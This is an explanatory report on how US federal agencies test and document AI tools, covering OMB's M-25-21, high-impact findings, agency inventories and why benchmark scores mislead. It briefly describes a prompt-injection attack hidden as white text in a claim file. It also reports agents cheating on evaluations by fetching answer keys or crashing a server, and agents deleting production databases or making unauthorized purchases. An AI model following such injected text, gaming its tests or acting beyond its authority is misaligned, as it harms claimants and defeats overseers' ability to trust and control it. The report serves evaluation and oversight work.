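# Proving that AI tools are reliable and secure enough for federal government use

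## What does it mean to prove that a government AI tool works?

United States federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in benefits, health care, law enforcement and office work. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Many of these tools mainly save typing. Others influence whether someone receives a disability payment or is visited by an investigator. Before an agency relies on such a tool for every case, it needs evidence that the tool is reliable and secure enough for the job. People disagree about what that evidence should look like, partly because they mean different things by "works".

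A hypothetical federal program receives a million benefit claims a year. An AI tool reads each claim with its supporting papers and recommends approval or denial. A caseworker looks at the recommendation and signs the decision. The setting is fairly ordinary. Brookings found that just over half of the AI uses that the Social Security Administration reported for 2025 support service delivery and benefits processing.

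Suppose the vendor reports 99% accuracy and the tool is that accurate in daily use. One recommendation in a hundred is then wrong, or 10,000 a year, which is about 40 every working day. We can't tell from the percentage alone whether that is tolerable, because every error counts equally toward it.

Suppose 700,000 of the million claimants qualify. If every error is a wrongful approval and the average award is $12,000 a year, the tool recommends $120 million a year in payments that the program does not owe. If every error is a wrongful denial, the tool recommends denying 10,000 of the people who qualify, about one in 70, and some of them will miss rent before they win an appeal. Errors can also be concentrated in one group. If 20,000 of the claims come from people with an uncommon illness and half of the errors fall on them, the error rate is 25% for that group and about 0.5% for everyone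 else, but the vendor can still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

### Four claims inside one word

"The tool works" can stand for at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is mostly not evidence for the others.

The most modest thing to prove is that the tool can do the task. This is capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If the tool gets 990 out of 1,000 old claims right in a trial, it has shown capability. Such a trial is useful, if only because a tool that fails it needs no further testing.

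Saying that the tool does the task consistently is a stronger claim. Princeton University researchers (2026) explained the difference in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. They say a system that succeeds at a task 70% of the time does not reliably succeed at it, since it may fail on any given attempt. They add that two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different patterns. For example, one claims tool might always go wrong on foreign pensions, which make up 1% of the claims, while another goes wrong on a different 1% each time it runs. Both are 99% accurate, but the program can send foreign pensions to its staff and use the first tool for the rest. It can't do this with the second tool, because a claim handled correctly on one run may be handled wrongly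 on the next.

A tool may also have to keep working when someone is trying to make it fail. Tests that use only ordinary cases don't measure this. For example, a firm that files claims for a fee could add white text to the white margin of a medical report, instructing the tool to recommend approval. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that hide instructions in material an AI system reads. A tool that is 99% accurate on honest claims might follow the hidden instructions every time, and the agency could not tell this from the accuracy figure. NIST uses a related term, robustness, for a system's ability to maintain its performance under a variety of circumstances. Those circumstances include odd formatting and clumsy wording, but an attacker is a harder test because he can keep trying until something works.

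The remaining claim, that using the tool improves on the existing process, is the one that justifies buying it. Caseworkers make mistakes too. If they used to decide 3% of claims wrongly, or 30,000 a year, the tool's 10,000 errors would be a large improvement. If they got only 0.5% wrong, the tool would double the errors. But the agency will run the tool and a caseworker together, and the pair may do better than either alone, or worse than the caseworker used to do if the caseworker starts accepting whatever the tool produces. A fair test therefore compares the whole old process with the whole new one, on the same mix of claims, and counts delay and cost as well as errors. The accuracy required also depends on how the agency uses the tool. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough when a system assists a person and still be inadequate when it works alone.

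### Reliability, dependability, assurance

The Princeton researchers quote NIST's definition of reliability, which NIST adopted from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a set time interval and under given conditions. The agency has to make a decision about each phrase in this definition.

"As required" means that somebody has to write the requirement down. The claims tool could be required to match what the law entitles a person to or what an experienced caseworker would have decided, and these sometimes differ. "Without failure" requires a definition of failure. A correct denial with a false reason attached might count as a failure, since the claimant will appeal against the reason. The time interval matters because one good month is weak evidence of how the tool will perform after Congress changes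 the rules. The given conditions are roughly what engineers call the operational profile, which is the mix of cases and conditions a tool meets in real use and how often each occurs. A trial on typed claims in English doesn't show how the tool handles handwritten claims in Spanish.

Dependability means justified trust in a system's service, and it covers reliability, safety and security. Safety is included because two tools that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. Assurance means having grounds, open to inspection, for confidence that a system meets stated requirements. A system can be dependable without assurance, just as a bridge may be sound even though no engineer has examined it. A vendor can also supply extensive documentation for a tool that is not dependable, which is why the definition requires the grounds to be open to inspection.

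None of this is mathematical proof. Programmers can sometimes prove that ordinary software has a property for every possible input, such as that a payment system never pays the same claim twice, by showing that the code meets an exact specification. Nobody has an exact specification of "this applicant is unable to work". Inspecting the tool's inner workings is also of limited help. Brookings observes that administrators can trace an unexpected result from a traditional database query step by step, but that the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be harder to explain or reproduce.

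An agency can observe the tool on a sample of cases and draw a conclusion with a margin of error. Proving that a federal AI tool works therefore means justifying a stated level of confidence in it. For the claims tool, a complete statement might be that, on claims like last year's, it is wrong less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. The 1% is a ceiling on the error rate. The 95% means that if the tool's true error rate were 1% or higher, the test would wrongly clear it at most one time in twenty. That confidence does not extend to claims unlike last year's.

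An agency has to choose the maximum error rate it will accept and how sure it must be that a tool stays below that rate. These choices depend on how much harm an error would do and to whom, so an agency can't make them using statistics alone. It can reasonably start using a tool that sorts incoming mail on weaker evidence than it would need for one that recommends cutting off a family's income.

### What failure looks like in three kinds of tool

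A classifier assigns a score or a label, such as "eligible" or "urgent." The FBI, for example, has reported using machine learning to triage threats at its field offices. A classifier's errors are either false alarms or misses, which are easy to define but not always easy to discover. Many classifiers have an adjustable cutoff, and an agency that moves it to get fewer misses will usually get more false alarms. Staff can count both kinds of error as long as they have trustworthy answers to compare with the classifier's.

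Errors are harder to count in the text that chat assistants produce. The common federal uses listed in the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* are answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising documents. There is no single right summary of a medical file. A summary can be fluent and accurate in every sentence but omit the one test result that decides the claim, or it can include a result that isn't in the file. A reader would have to check the file to notice either error, but the agency bought the assistant so that people wouldn't have to do that.

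An agent takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. It might request records, update a database or send a letter. NIST describes agents as systems that can automate complex tasks on behalf of users. Because agents act, their failures can have direct effects. The Princeton researchers' examples range from results in the wrong format to deleted production databases and unauthorized purchases. An accuracy score counts each of these as one failure, regardless of severity. The researchers also found that most agents cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail, so an agency cannot rely on an agent to hand over the hard cases. Longer tasks are also more likely to fail. If a job takes 20 steps, and each step independently goes right 99% of the time, the whole job goes right only about 82% of the time.

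The claims tool, as described, outputs approve or deny, as a classifier does, even if a large language model produces the output. If the vendor adds a written explanation for the caseworker, the tool can also fail in the ways a chat assistant can. If it can also request missing records or suspend a payment, it becomes an agent. Test results from the earlier version would not cover the new behavior, even if the product kept its name.

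### Who does what in the federal government

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that set agencies' duties when they use AI. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or similar interests. Each agency has a chief AI officer who coordinates its use of AI and oversees how it manages the risks. The second Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI but kept these officers, as Brookings notes.

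The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology, among other things, for other agencies. It runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out AI models. It also houses FedRAMP, the program that assesses the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result.

NIST develops measurement methods, guidelines and standards for AI, which are voluntary for industry. Its center for advanced AI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST's page on CAISSI describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological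 and chemical weapons, and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It also has an agreement with GSA to support evaluation when the government procures AI for USAi. But it has no general duty to pass or fail a particular agency's benefits tool, and the agency remains responsible for that judgment.

Auditors come in afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and examines programs across the government. An inspector general works inside a single agency, auditing and investigating it with legal protection from its management. Both can publish their findings and recommend changes, but neither can order an agency to switch off a tool.

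### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

NIST's center gets its odd name from an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on September 29. Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and federal law still covers the same technologies unless Congress changes it.

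The official term "superintelligence" (SI) takes its definition from the one for AI already in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal AI policy, which describes a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Outside government, the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Because a simple program that scores benefit claims meets the official definition as fully as the most advanced language model, the term "SI" in a federal document doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Agencies also haven't completely switched to the new term. In December, Giella found "SI" and "AI" side by side on pages of the State Department and the Department of Energy.

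The change could still acquire legal force, because Trump also asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence by November 28. The order requires the definition to reflect the powers of frontier systems, which "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name*, Schlangen (2026) worries that if such a narrow definition replaced the broad ones in current law, everyday government algorithms could drop out of federal oversight. The claims tool is the sort of system at risk, because it may only automate a discrete aspect of a caseworker's judgment, even though it does so a million times a year. Schlangen wants the White House to publish a table of every law, memo, regulation and standard contract clause that the new definition would affect, and to add a clause that keeps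 existing AI rules in place.

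## What must a federal agency document before it uses AI, and do agencies do it?

Most of the current rules for something like the claims tool are in one document, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known by its number, M-25-21. In it, OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster, but to test and assess every high-impact use before starting it. He gave them until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the rules, and told them to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. Public records suggest that many agencies still had a lot to document, although most of those records date from before the deadline.

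M-25-21 was still in force on August 27, 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that the memo overrides OPM's own advice if the two conflict. OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced it since. In December 2025, OMB issued a separate memo on large language models. GovExec (2025) reported that it requires models in federal use to put accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. That memo concerns the content of a model's answers, and M-25-21 still sets the duties to test and document.

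### Which uses count as high-impact

M-25-21 covers nearly all executive agencies and nearly everything they might call AI. Vought ruled out exempting any system for being too simple, so the memo covers even a basic statistical formula with weights learned from past claims. It does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its practices for high-impact AI.

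A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following: civil rights or privacy; access to things like housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; health or safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets such as classified information.

The claims tool clearly meets the second condition, since a denial can cost someone their income. Whether it meets the first is harder to judge because OMB did not define "principal basis". A caseworker's signature doesn't settle the question, because Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But he added in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision.

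To make this easier, OMB listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume are high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, screening job applicants, and translating conversations that directly inform an agency's decision. The claims tool falls under government benefits, a category that covers deciding requests, checking continued eligibility, and detecting fraud. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong for a particular tool must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

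### Testing and the impact assessment

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The first is testing before deployment, to which Vought gave two sentences.

The first sentence requires agencies to develop tests and plans for reducing risk that reflect the outcomes they expect in the real world, and to identify the benefits they expect. A vendor's score on a general benchmark would hardly satisfy this for the claims tool, because the benchmark contains none of the program's claims. The program would do better to run the tool on old claims for which it is confident of the right answers, and compare its results with those answers. It would want to include handwritten claims and foreign pensions as well as easy claims.

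The second sentence applies to agencies that can't access the source code, model or data, as often happens when they rent AI as an online service. They must test another way, such as by querying the service and checking the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting results back. Many agencies probably need this fallback. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies reported who did the work.

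Of the two suggested methods, having the program's own staff send the claims gives better evidence, because they see every output and can run the same claim twice to check whether the answer changes. If the vendor runs the test, the program sees only what the vendor sends back, and the vendor has a copy of the test. A later version of the tool could learn from those claims and score very well on them without getting better at new ones. Vought encouraged agencies to check for this, but only "where practicable", and whether they can check depends partly on their contracts.

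The second practice is the AI impact assessment, which the agency must complete before deployment and update periodically. It must state the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process. OMB accepts "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" as support, so the claims program could count errors under the old and new processes or write a paragraph explaining why it expects shorter waits.

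The assessment must also describe the data behind the tool, including the data used to test it, and explain why they suit the tool's purpose. It must cover possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, include plans for reducing any harm, and summarize costs and savings. It also needs a schedule for reassessment and a procedure for reassessing the tool after a significant modification, meaning a change that would make earlier evaluations misleading. For example, if the vendor gave the claims tool the power to suspend payments, the program would have to reassess it.

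Someone else in the agency, who must be independent and must not have helped develop the AI, then reviews the document. When an agency buys a tool from a vendor, nearly everyone on its staff meets the second requirement, including people in the office that wants the tool, so the reviewer's impartiality depends largely on how seriously the agency takes the independence requirement. The reviewer has no veto, but their comments on gaps and concerns go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk.

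That official signs the assessment. Vought wants agencies to assign this to trained people at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose someone who is accountable for the program's results. For the claims tool, this might be the manager of the benefits program. She knows how a wrongful denial affects a claimant, and she will have to deal with the appeals. She may also have a backlog of 100,000 claims that she badly wants to reduce. The agency still needs a separate authorization to operate, which covers the information system's security and privacy risks.

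The other five practices mostly apply once the tool is running. OMB qualified nearly all of them.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Test and review the AI periodically to find harm, security problems and changes in the tool or its use | "where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate it | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe against serious harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
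| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the use | "where appropriate" |

### Three ways around the practices

An agency can avoid some or all of this work by running a pilot, obtaining a waiver or finding that the use is not high-impact after all.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The exemption makes sense because an agency cannot describe how a tool performs in real use before anyone has used it, but OMB did not define "limited". The claims program could run the tool on 2,000 claims in one office for a month, or on 200,000 claims across a region for a year, and call either one a pilot,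 even though claimants would get real decisions in both cases. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet been deployed, though many of these would not be high-impact anyway.

To waive a practice, the chief AI officer must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification. A slow or expensive test would not be reason enough, unless the delay seriously held up critical work.

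An agency's chief AI officer has mixed incentives, because the officer is supposed to get the agency to use more AI and also decides which safeguards it can skip. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and promises that accountability for AI will follow the existing process for government technology, without new layers of approval.

The easiest way for an agency to avoid all seven practices at once is to find that the use is not high-impact. The agency must document the finding and publish a summary, but it does not have to renew the finding each year or show that the practices would do any harm. An agency that wanted to start using the claims tool quickly would have good reason to try this before asking for a waiver.

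### Why OMB set no error rate

OMB did not set a maximum error rate, a minimum number of test cases or a level of confidence in the memo. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), by computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and law professor Andrew Selbst, explains why OMB might write rules this way. Friedler contributed to M-24-10, the Biden administration's version of the memo, which OMB issued in March 2024 and Vought replaced. Friedler and Selbst point out that federal agencies use AI for jobs as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide, so a single error rate could not suit both. Missing one bullfrog in ten may not matter much, but missing one suicidal veteran in ten could be terrible,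 or could be a big improvement on what clinicians manage without the tool. People who work in the field can judge this better than OMB can.

Friedler and Selbst also give a more practical reason. One technical office in OMB would have to oversee thousands of uses and is unlikely to have experts in all the subjects involved, so it needs rules it can easily check. Its staff can see whether an agency has completed an impact assessment, but they may not be able to tell whether the medical test described in it was any good. Friedler and Selbst conclude that these limits necessarily lead to rules that focus more on procedures for managing risk than on outcomes.

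A federal error limit could also weaken the responsibility of the official who signs. If OMB allowed benefit tools an error rate of 2%, a manager whose tool was wrong 1.9% of the time could cite the rule and stop asking which people were affected by the errors.

These are good reasons not to set one number for the whole government, but OMB could have required each agency to write down its own number before testing. As the memo stands, the claims program could test the tool on 20 old claims and, if it got them all right, report a perfect score in its assessment. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would get all 20 right more than a third of the time, and would then make 50,000 wrong recommendations a year. The internal reviewer might object to such a small test, but the official could sign anyway without breaking any rule about sample size.

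Requiring each agency to state its own limit would avoid the problems that Friedler and Selbst describe. The bullfrog team and the suicide prevention team could choose different limits, and an OMB employee with no medical training could check that both had chosen one. An agency that committed to a limit in advance also couldn't decide afterwards that whatever the tool scored was good enough. Some agencies would pick lenient limits, but inspectors general could criticize those limits because they would be stated explicitly.

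Canada does this differently, though it doesn't set error rates either. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, a Canadian agency fills in a questionnaire about the stakes, the context, the system and how the agency will reduce risk. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels for things like peer review and human oversight. A senior official in charge of the program can approve the two lowest levels, the head of the department must approve the third, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve the fourth. Canada also requires agencies to publish the assessments. An American benefits manager could sign off on a very risky tool if her agency had given her that authority, and M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish what she signed. But a Canadian agency can offset a serious risk by scoring well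 on other questions, while an American agency is supposed to follow every minimum practice.

M-24-10 had no general error limit either, but it was more specific about testing. Friedler and Selbst quote its instructions that tests should follow the field's best practices and account for the people who operate the system as well as the technology. Neither instruction is in the testing section of M-25-21. The second would have been especially useful for the claims tool, because the program needs to know how often the tool and the caseworker are wrong together. M-24-10 also called for quantifiable measures of benefit. An agency that couldn't produce them was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

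It isn't clear how many of these cuts were deliberate changes of policy. The new memo has about 9,700 words and the old one about 14,700, and Friedler and Selbst think some text may have been cut just to shorten it. They are more confident about other changes. Vought merged two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into "high-impact" AI. He dropped the requirements to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out of such decisions. He also removed the words "equity" and "bias". Agencies no longer have to reduce harmful disparities that fall short of unlawful discrimination.

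Dropping the notice requirement could also make errors harder to find. A claimant can still appeal a denial, but she may not know that a tool recommended it, so her appeal probably won't mention the tool. If the program doesn't match appeals to the tool's recommendations, it loses one of the few sources of information about wrongful denials. It could easily miss a group with an unusually high error rate, such as the claimants with an uncommon illness in the earlier example, since M-25-21 does not require agencies to report error rates by group.

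Some of the changes made requirements stricter or had little effect. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies must now disclose their waivers publicly. Agencies must still keep inventories, and they must still follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst were more struck by how much the second Trump administration had kept than by what it had changed.

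### The personnel office's reading of "principal basis"

The meaning of "principal basis" became more important in August 2026, when OPM director Scott Kupor advised agencies on when hiring tools count as high-impact in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM wants agencies to use more AI. In its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complained that hiring takes 87 days on average (the administration's target is 80) and that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

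Screening job applicants is one of the 15 categories of AI use presumed to be high-impact. Kupor argues that a tool's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. On this view, AI use is generally not high-impact when it involves drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files for completeness before a job offer, or analyzing past hiring as a whole. In an appendix, Kupor extends the argument to tools that score and rank candidates, as long as an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

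Under Kupor's conditions, the official must read the whole application as well as the AI's summary, and must justify the decision from the underlying documents. The use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the outputs without checking them, whatever the written procedure requires, or if an official rejects someone for reasons that merely repeat the AI's. For résumé screening, the agency must also establish the tool's accuracy by sampling enough cases to justify relying on it, although he, like Vought, doesn't give a number.

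Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the guidance was mostly a step forward because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he worried, in an interview for *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), that a tool could strongly influence a decision without being subject to the minimum practices. A recommendation about a job applicant is likely to affect who gets the job, even if a person makes the final choice. He noted that several agencies had already used similar reasoning in their inventories.

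Kupor is right that a summary is not much of a basis for a decision if the official reads everything behind it, but an agency would need evidence that its officials really do this every day and under time pressure. Once the agency accepts that they do, the use is no longer high-impact, and M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test or monitor the tool. Kupor offers model wording that commits agencies to revisit a finding if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but he presents it as a convenience, not a requirement.

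The benefits program could try the same argument, although OPM's advice is only about hiring. A million claims a year is about 4,000 every working day. If a caseworker needs half an hour to read a claim properly, the program needs 250 caseworkers reading claims full-time. If it buys the tool so that it can manage with 50, each claim gets six minutes, which is probably not enough to read a medical file and reach an independent view. The program will therefore have difficulty saving most of its caseworkers' time while plausibly claiming that the tool is not a principal basis for their decisions. Staff cuts make this worse. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the conclusion in its title to a technology official at the Department of Agriculture.

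### What agencies have reported

The main public evidence of compliance is the inventory of AI uses that most agencies must publish every year. The 2025 inventories listed 69% more uses than the 2024 inventories. Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the two categories that "high-impact" replaced.

The share may have fallen because many of the new uses are routine office work, so the drop does not prove that agencies are avoiding the label. To check, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that had been rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Another eight uses became high-impact for the first time. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

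One of the downgraded uses was the FBI's tool for triaging threats. A tool that ranks a serious threat near the bottom can delay the response, even though agents may well read every report before they act on it. Whether the FBI has to follow the minimum practices depends on whether such a ranking is a principal basis for what it does next, which is hard to judge.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk management. That is a poor result, but the figure doesn't show how many tests agencies had completed or how many tools were running under waivers. An entry with one missing answer counts the same as an entry with no answers, and a missing answer about testing could mean that nobody tested the tool or that nobody filled in the form.

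The 2025 inventories were due in January 2026, about three months before the deadline for documenting the minimum practices, so an agency with gaps in January could have filled them by April. The next annual inventories should give a better picture. OMB can also ask agencies for their documentation at any time, but M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot use it to demand the test results for the tool that recommended denying her claim.

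The evidence from after the deadline covers only a few agencies. In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a new report that found the Internal Revenue Service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

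The Small Business Administration (SBA), which makes and guarantees loans to small businesses, published no inventories of its AI uses for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory came out in March 2026 and listed seven uses, none of them close to full implementation. In May, GAO recommended that the SBA establish procedures for its inventory reporting.

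The SBA's inspector general went further in an advisory released on September 28. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not finished its AI strategy or convened its AI governance board, Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. It had also left out of its inventory a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans.

The inspector general believed that the fraud pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraudulent use of government services is high-impact, so an agency that disagrees should have a written explanation. If the project is small and short enough to count as a pilot under the memo, the SBA could skip the minimum practices, but it would still need a certificate from its chief AI officer.

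The managers may have been thinking of the investigator who reviews a flagged loan and decides what to do, while the inspector general may have been thinking of the business owner, who would not be under investigation if the model had not flagged the loan. OMB's definition doesn't clearly settle which of them is right. Without a process for deciding such cases, the SBA would probably have the same argument about the next tool.

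The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include creating a process to identify high-impact uses and updating the inventory at least once a year. The inspector general will close the recommendations when the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

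## Why does a high test score not show that a tool is reliable?

M-25-21 leaves the choice of test to each agency, so the first evidence an agency sees will often be a benchmark score from the vendor. Suppose the vendor of the claims tool reports a score of 90% on a public benchmark about disability claims. Someone wrote perhaps 500 test items and an answer key for the benchmark. A program sent each item to the tool with instructions on how to answer and collected the replies. A grader, which may be a simple matching program or another language model, marked each reply right or wrong. The score is the number of right replies divided by 500.

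A test score depends on the model and on how testers set it up. They decide how long the model may reason before it answers, and they choose its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its task and carries out its actions. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* moved Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to a different scaffold and corrected a few grading errors by hand. The results improved so much that it declared one benchmark solved. An agency that buys the same model inside a different product should not expect the same score.

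### How the test itself can mislead

A model may do well on a benchmark because it has already seen the answers. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published test items, a problem evaluators call contamination. An agent that can browse the web can also look up the answers during the test. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents taking GAIA, a test of general assistant work, in many cases went straight to a website that hosts a copy of it. The agents could also open a file containing the correct answers, until the researchers noticed and removed the answers.

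Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the past test records of NIST's center for advanced AI for cheating. They found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. The 4.8% came from a security test in which agents crashed a server when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw. Even a few percentage points matter a lot to an agency that wants an error rate below 1%. Testers can prevent some cheating by keeping the test items private, as NIST has begun to do in a program that Kelley (2026) described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

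A secret test can still contain the wrong cases. Suppose a tool is right on 98% of typed claims but only 60% of handwritten ones. If the benchmark contains only typed claims and a tenth of the program's real claims are handwritten, the tool's accuracy in real use is 94.2%, and it makes 58,000 errors a year instead of the 20,000 the program would expect from the benchmark score. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, introduces a draft method for building a test around an organization's own objectives. The claims program would need something like it to include handwritten claims in the right proportion.

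Answer keys contain mistakes too, so an agent can handle a task correctly and still lose the point. τ-bench, a popular benchmark for agents, simulates customer service, and its original airline section had 50 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of them because another team had found errors in the other 24.

A test that the claims program builds from old claims may have the same problem, because the obvious answer key is the caseworkers' original decisions. If the caseworkers got 3% of the claims wrong, a perfect tool would score 97%, while a tool that matched every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%. The program could avoid this by having experienced staff decide the test claims again without seeing the original decisions, but this is slow and expensive, which is probably why people use old decisions.

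A fixed benchmark also usually contains only one wording of each item. One claimant might write that she can't stand for more than ten minutes, and another that he has to sit down after ten minutes on his feet. A caseworker would treat these as the same fact, and a language model usually will too, but a test that includes only one of the sentences can't show whether it does.

Finally, testers often run each item only once. If a tool gets a certain claim right half the time, a single run will record either a success or a failure, and neither describes the tool well.

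### Two tools that both score 90%

Two versions of the claims tool could each be right on 90% of claims. The steady tool is always right on typed claims and always wrong on handwritten ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The erratic tool has a separate 10% chance of being wrong each time it reads a claim, even if it has read that claim before. A benchmark that runs each item once would give both tools about the same score.

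Researchers use two measures to tell such tools apart. Pass@k is the chance that a tool succeeds at least once in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts, which is closer to what a benefits program needs. The steady tool's pass^5 is still 90%, because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. The erratic tool's is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

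The program can avoid the steady tool's failures by sending every handwritten claim to its staff, as with the foreign pensions in the earlier example. If it sends the same 100,000 claims to staff when using the erratic tool, 90,000 errors remain among the other 900,000 claims. Choosing a different 100,000 would not help, because nothing distinguishes the claims that the erratic tool gets wrong.

| For a million claims a year | Steady tool | Erratic tool |
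|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations with no safeguard | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Claims it gets right on five runs out of five | 90% | 59% |
| Errors left if staff take all handwritten claims | 0 | 90,000 |
| Errors left if the tool reads each claim twice and staff take those where it disagrees with itself | 100,000 | 10,000 |

As the last row shows, running the erratic tool twice can expose most of its errors. If the errors are independent, the two runs disagree on 18% of claims and make the same mistake on only 1%. Staff would have to review the 180,000 claims where the runs disagree, and the program would still have 10,000 errors that it couldn't locate. Running the steady tool twice would expose none of its errors. Repetition is also much less useful for an agent that acts, since the agent may already have sent the letter or stopped the payment on the first run.

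Real tools fail in both ways, and the program can't tell the proportions from an accuracy score. To find them, it has to run the same claims through the tool several times.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who wrote to NIST about AI 800-2, tried to measure such differences systematically. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have studied failure for decades, and divided agent reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

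| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when software tools time out or return errors |
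| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or interfaces change |
| | Wording | Accuracy when testers rephrase the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
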